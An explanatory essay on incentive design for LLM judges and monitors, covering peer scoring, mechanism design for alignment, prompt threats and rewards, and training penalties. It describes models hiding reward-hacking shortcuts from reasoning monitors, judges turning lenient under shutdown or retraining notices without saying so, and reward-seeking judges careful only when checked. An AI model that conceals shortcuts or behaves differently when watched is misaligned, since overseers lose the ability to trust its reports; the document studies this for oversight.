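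The proof compares only the number of checks. It assumes that rewards such as grades or points cost nothing and that reviewers are unbiased, though they may make random mistakes. If the reviewer is another LLM that shares the judges' blind spots, checking more often won't help. Where nobody can evaluate the work reliably, as may be true of some work by the strongest models, there is nothing to check against, and peer prediction may still be the best option.

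Some designs try to make each check more useful. In a design by de Alfaro and colleagues, trusted reviewers check only the top layer of a hierarchy, and each layer checks the one below. Gao and colleagues suggest making the chance of a check depend on what the judges report. *JuryProbe* (2026) does something like this for panels of LLM judges that tend to accept the same false claims. It estimates when a panel's agreement is poor evidence and sends the riskiest acceptances to be checked against outside sources. A policy like this concentrates checks where shared errors are most likely, but purely random checks are still needed to test whether the risk estimates are accurate.

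### When preferences and abilities are unknown

All these schemes assume a judge cares only about its pay or score, but a language model may have acquired other goals in training and may hide what it can do. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, ask what peer scoring can achieve when the designer knows neither the agents' preferences nor their abilities. They treat preferences as a description of consistent behaviour, so they need no view on whether a model really wants anything.

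Each agent reports its "type", meaning its preferences, its abilities and its beliefs about the other agents. If the reported type would assign probability *b* to what the other agents actually report, and *B* is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities it assigns, the agent's reward is

Λ(2*b* − *B*) − (the value that the reported type places on the outcome)

The first part is a scoring rule, scaled by Λ, whose average score is highest when the agent reports its true beliefs. The second part cancels the agent's own interest in the outcome. The agent receives an unlimited penalty for any action other than the one the designer recommends.

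This version of their numerical example has two auditors who both prefer to approve software. Half of all packages are safe, and in those neither auditor finds a flaw. In an unsafe package, exactly one of them finds the flaw. The designer wants them to approve a package only if neither found anything. An auditor who found nothing believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other also found nothing. An auditor who found a flaw is certain that the other didn't. With Λ = 1, the scores are as follows.

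| Auditor's report | Score if the other reports nothing | Score if the other reports a flaw | Average if it found nothing | Average if it found a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7/9 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 7/9 |
| A flaw | 1 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |

In both cases an auditor earns 2/9 more by being honest, so the auditors report truthfully and approve only safe packages. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works for any number of agents and any behaviour the agents are capable of, if Λ is large enough.

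This score works only if different types have different beliefs about the other agents and the designer knows which beliefs go with which type. If a model with harmful goals expects the same reports from its peers as a harmless one, the score can't separate them. If two types disagree by only one percentage point about whether a peer will report a flaw, the gain from honesty is 0.0002Λ, so Λ must exceed 5,000 to outweigh a preference worth 1. A developer can freely multiply a training reward, but an operator who works for money can't pay an unlimited penalty.

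Truth-telling is also not the only equilibrium. If one auditor always reports a flaw and the other always reports nothing, the scores in the table give neither auditor a reason to change, and the pair rejects every package. Bergemann and colleagues leave it to future work to exclude such outcomes and present their result as a benchmark. Qiu and colleagues' method needs less knowledge because an expert model estimates the probabilities, but the method elicits only answers, not preferences or abilities.

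Bergemann and colleagues also consider an evaluator without peers. A strong model can identify the right action, a number between 0 and 1, but its preferred action is higher by an amount called its bias. A weaker monitor can detect this bias but not the right action, and has a bias of its own. The human's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the right one. For a monitor with a bias of 0.1, their formulas give these average losses.

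| What the monitor may do | Loss if the strong model is unbiased | Loss if its bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model act freely or impose the action 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Choose which actions to allow | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Choose any reward | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor with more power corrects a badly biased model better, but it also imposes its own bias on a model that had none. To prevent this, the designer lets the monitor choose only from a prepared menu of rewards, each designed to cancel one bias in the strong model. If the monitor misstates the bias, the rewards make an extreme action attractive to the strong model. The monitor would dislike that action even more than the right one, so it does best by reporting the bias truthfully. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

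Like slashing, this punishes honest mistakes. With a limit of 0.1, the extreme action has to be about 1.56. If the monitor accidentally understates the strong model's bias by 0.05, the model takes this action 5% of the time, and the human's average loss is about 0.020. Without the extreme actions, the loss from the same mistake would have been about 0.002.

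## Penalties addressed to the model itself

Slashing can improve a judge only through its operator, who may replace or retrain it after losing money. An operator can also penalize the model directly, by threatening it in the prompt or lowering its reward in training. Adding a threat to the prompt takes almost no effort or money, so it would be worth doing if it made verdicts more accurate.

### Offering a model money

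In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a grid. Each model attempted each task 20 times with each of five prompts. One prompt promised $0.50 for every correct answer, one ruled out any payment and one didn't mention money. The other two were the payment and no-payment prompts, each preceded by a statement that the model was a human participant.

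Average accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt promised payment, 68.1% when it ruled out payment and 68.5% when it didn't mention money. Models posing as human participants scored 68.6% with or without the promise. Given the reported standard errors, the true effect of the promise could be between a loss of about one percentage point and a gain of about two. For a single model on a single task, most differences were 10 points (two answers out of 20) or less, and a model that improved on one task often did worse on another.

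Belotti and colleagues say that a model has no effort to hold back because its architecture fixes the amount of computation. The architecture fixes the computation for each word, but a model can write more words of reasoning before it answers. The experiment left limited room for this because it capped each response at 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) and counted longer ones as wrong. Average accuracy was already 90% or more on half of the tasks.

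*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with threats. The researchers tested five older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 1,305 tasks ranging from programming to creative writing. Before each task they inserted a sentence, such as a promise of $1,000, a threat of financial loss or a statement that the work was pointless. GPT-4o then rated the responses from 1 to 7 on seven qualities, such as completeness and apparent effort.

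Calling the work pointless made the responses of all five models shorter and worse. The encouraging sentences had mixed effects. The threatened loss was the most consistent. It made responses longer, and it improved performance and apparent effort more than the promised reward did in every model except Llama 3.1. Nahum and colleagues plot the sizes of these changes without listing them, but give figures for a related test in which models chose between two tasks. The models picked a task with a $1,000 reward 81% of the time and one described as futile 12.5% of the time, compared with 50% when neither task had such a label.

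The higher ratings don't show that a threatened judge would be more accurate. LLM judges tend to rate longer responses higher, so the ratings may partly reflect length, and a longer explanation doesn't make a verdict correct.

### Why asking for effort works better

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) investigated whether models work harder for outcomes they seem to prefer. Seven models first chose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. Their choices were consistent enough to predict new ones with 94% accuracy. Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal summaries, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome highly in one version of the prompt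 and low in the other.

Three LLM judges compared the two entries without seeing the prompts. If the ranking had no effect, the entry written for the preferred outcome would win half the time. Zhou and Ackerman also tested three other changes to the prompt. The table shows how often the entry written with the first version won, excluding ties.

| Versions of the prompt | Essays | Grant summaries | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
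|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, or a less preferred one | 50% | 54% | 53% | 48% | 51% |
| Strong appeal to do well, or no appeal | 84% | 81% | 81% | 62% | 77% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 74% | 61% | 55% | 54% | 61% |
| Harmful cause, or no cause | 41% | 30% | 47% | 44% | 40.5% |

The outcome's rank made no detectable difference. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change this. Models do respond to some consequences, though, as the results for harmful causes show.

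By contrast, appealing for good work had a large effect. Part of the effect again came from length, because the appeal added an average of 17 words to an essay and 66 to an incident report, and the judges tended to prefer longer entries. But the reports also contained more concrete recommendations, and the translations were more fluent.

These experiments disagree less than they seem to. Belotti and colleagues counted exact answers, whereas the other two teams had LLMs rate open-ended writing, which a model can improve by adding detail. Only Nahum and colleagues threatened a loss, so Belotti and colleagues' result doesn't rule out an effect of threats on accuracy. Still, a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" is more like Belotti and colleagues' tasks than like an essay. For an operator who wants a judge to check every step of a calculation, asking for this directly is more promising than threatening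 the judge with a made-up fine.

### A penalty as an instruction about doubt

A stated penalty could still be useful as information about which mistakes matter most. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts that praised caution with prompts that praised competence, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Praise for caution led to fewer confident errors and more hedging, and slightly improved accuracy when the model reasoned at length. Praise for competence led to shorter and riskier answers. The comparison covered only one model, but it suggests that wording can change when a model commits to an answer, even if it barely changes what the model can solve.

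Suppose a judge earns one point for a correct verdict, loses *c* points for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. To maximise its expected score, it should give a verdict only if its chance of being right exceeds

*c*/(1 + *c*)

With a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 75%. A judge that is right on 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, would be right on 80% overall. If it follows the rule, it abstains on the hard cases and is right on 95% of the cases it answers, but its ability hasn't changed and someone else has to judge the hard cases.

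The rule works only if the judge can tell easy cases from hard ones. A judge that assigns full confidence to its wrong answers will never abstain on them, however large the stated penalty. If the judge reports its confidence as a number, the operator can apply the threshold afterwards and test different values without changing the prompt.

### When the judge knows what its verdict will cause

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told LLM judges how their verdicts would affect the model being judged. Three judges labeled each of 1,520 responses safe or unsafe under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The neutral prompt mentioned no consequences. Each of the other three added a short notice that the judged model would be retrained if it scored low, permanently shut down if it scored low, or released to millions of users if it scored high.

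The largest drops on the safety questions came from borderline responses, such as one that explains which household chemicals react but leaves out the safety advice. The table shows how many of these responses the judges called unsafe on HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful content.

| Judge | No notice | Retraining | Shutdown | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
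| DeepSeek-R1, 32 billion | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

The drop of 9.8 points for DeepSeek-R1, or about 15 of 150 responses, happened when the judge was told that high scores would lead to release. Gupta and colleagues had expected this notice to make judges stricter, since releasing an unsafe model would endanger many people. They suggest that training has made models generally tend to avoid conflict when an evaluation has important consequences.

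The average effect is much smaller. The notices reduced "unsafe" verdicts by an average of 5.9 points on borderline responses to HarmBench questions, but by only 1.3 points on borderline responses from WildGuard, another safety collection. Gupta and colleagues give averages of 2.2 to 3.5 points for each judge and notice across all types of response, but their detailed results for the two collections imply lower averages, between 0.3 and 2.6 points.

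The reported count of 58 of 72 comparisons in the lenient direction includes cases with no change. In the detailed results, "unsafe" verdicts became less common in 46 comparisons and more common in 16, with no change in 10. Most comparisons still shifted toward leniency, but they aren't independent. Each group of three shares one neutral result, so if that result had a high share of "unsafe" verdicts by chance, all three notices would appear to make the judge more lenient.

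It isn't clear that the consequences caused the change. The three notices described very different consequences but tended to have the same effect. The experiment also didn't include a notice of similar length about something irrelevant, so perhaps any extra text about an important evaluation would do the same. Leniency isn't always a mistake, either. On HarmBench, the share of harmless answers that Qwen2.5 wrongly called unsafe was 10% without a notice and 7.3% with any of the three, which suggests a higher threshold for calling anything unsafe.

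Gupta and colleagues then searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that the notices had influenced it, using terms such as "retrain", "shut down", "consequence" and "production". They found none in 4,560 judgments. If the reasoning does leave out this influence, an operator who reads it would not notice the effect. But a word search can miss paraphrases, and the lack of any matches is surprising because reasoning about drugs or weapons might well mention "production" or a harmful "consequence" for unrelated reasons. It would be worth checking that the search covered the full reasoning.

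An operator can avoid the problem by not mentioning the consequences in the judge's prompt. Gupta and colleagues recommend this kind of blind evaluation, which is free and works regardless of why the notices had an effect.

### What a threat to the judge would have to show

In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the judged model faced the consequences, so the results don't show how a judge responds to a threat against itself. Nahum and colleagues threatened the model doing the task, but the task was not judging other answers. A direct test would give a judge the same set of answers under three prompts: one warning that the operator will shut it down for wrong verdicts, one with no warning, and one with an irrelevant warning of the same length. The answers would need known correct labels.

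The test also has to count both unsafe responses the judge misses and safe ones it wrongly flags. Suppose 20 of 100 responses are unsafe. Without the threat, a judge catches 12 of them and wrongly flags 8 safe ones, so it is right 84 times. With the threat, it catches 16 but wrongly flags 20, so it is right only 76 times. Someone who looked only at the unsafe responses would conclude that the threat had worked.

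Detecting small effects requires many verdicts. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 82%, an experiment needs about 6,000 independent verdicts with each prompt, or fewer if the evaluator judges the same answers under every prompt. At roughly a penny per call, an operator considering adding a threat to millions of prompts can afford this.

### Penalising what a model writes about its conduct

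A penalty in training can change behaviour even if the model ignores threats, but the change depends on what triggers the penalty. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), examines a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Google measured how often the model took shortcuts (ways to score well without properly doing the task) and how often it mentioned them.

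During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. The drop in shortcut-related terms therefore greatly exaggerated the improvement. Many of the remaining mentions may just have become shorter.

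This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run.

A penalty can remove the sign of misconduct without stopping the misconduct, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 1 and a shortcut earns 1.3, minus 0.5 if the model's reasoning mentions it. A mentioned shortcut then earns 0.8, less than honest work, while an unmentioned one still earns 1.3. In this example, each round of training multiplies the share of each behaviour by *e* to the power of its reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

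| Round | Honest work | Shortcuts it mentions | Shortcuts it doesn't mention | All shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 27% | 3% | 30% |
| 5 | 75% | 11% | 14% | 25% |
| 10 | 52% | 3% | 45% | 48% |
| 15 | 21% | 0.4% | 79% | 79% |

At first the penalty reduces total shortcuts from 30% to 25%, and the developer might stop checking at this point. Silent shortcuts are rare to begin with, but they earn the most reward, so they eventually become the most common behavior. Meanwhile, the developer sees admitted shortcuts fall almost to zero.

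With no penalty, shortcuts would spread even faster in this example and reach 90% by round 10, but the model would still mention most of them, so the developer could find and fix the flaw in the grader. If the penalty applied to every shortcut, mentioned or not, their share would fall to 5% by round 10. Penalizing every shortcut requires evidence about the conduct itself, such as results from hidden tests that a shortcut would fail. Hochberg's warning that a training penalty can select for whatever the monitor misses applies here because only the written reasoning is monitored.

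The model in Google's run did tasks, but the same thing could happen with a judge. A judge might favour answers from a famous company and sometimes say so in its reasoning. If the developer penalises these remarks, the judge may stop mentioning the company but keep its preference. It would be better to show the judge the same answer under different companies' names and penalise any difference between the verdicts. This targets the bias directly. However, a judge could avoid the penalty by giving every answer the same score, so the training also has to reward correct verdicts.

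### Training judges to avoid confident mistakes

Developers already train reward models with a penalty for wrong and overconfident verdicts. Training a reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible is the same as minimising, for each pair of answers,

log(1 + exp(−*m*))

where *m* is the score of the answer people preferred minus the score of the other. If the model favours the right answer by 3 points, the penalty is 0.05. If it gives both the same score, the penalty is 0.69, and if it favours the wrong one by 3 points, the penalty is 3.05. A confident mistake therefore costs more than four times as much as admitting ignorance.

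In Wolf and colleagues' repeated retraining, the penalty made each new reward model more accurate on the policy's latest answers, but it can correct mistakes only on the kinds of answers that appear in training.

Training an LLM judge with a simple reward for correct verdicts gives it no incentive to report its doubts. If it has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is the same whether it reports 60% or 100% confidence. Magableh's penalty for risk forecasts, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, would change this. If an answer has a 60% chance of being good, reporting 100% gives an expected penalty of 0.40, while reporting 60% gives the lowest possible expected penalty, 0.24.

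The squared penalty trains the judge to match its training labels, even when those labels are wrong. Suppose human reviewers approve 80% of the well-written wrong answers in the training data. The judge then minimises its penalty by giving such answers an 80% chance of being good. It would look perfectly calibrated in any test that used the same reviewers, and training it longer or raising the penalty wouldn't correct the error. The same happens if the labels come from a panel of LLMs that all miss the same kinds of error.

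Unequal penalties can also distort the verdicts. If the penalty is 5 points for approving a bad answer and 1 point for rejecting a good one, the judge does best by approving only answers with more than a 5/6 (83%) chance of being good. Suppose 80% of the answers are good and the judge can't tell them apart. It will learn to reject them all, because its average penalty will be 0.8 points, compared with 1 point for approving them all. A 5-to-1 ratio may be right for software that could destroy a company's data, but the developer should choose the ratio according to the damage each error does.

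A judge trained in this way has its own grader, so it could become reward-seeking and take care only when it expects someone to check its verdicts. The developer can test for this by checking its verdicts on cases that look exactly like its ordinary work. These cases have to stay out of training, and some should be answers that another system has optimised against the finished judge. If the judge is much less accurate on these optimised answers than on ordinary ones, the training penalties haven't covered the errors that matter most in use.
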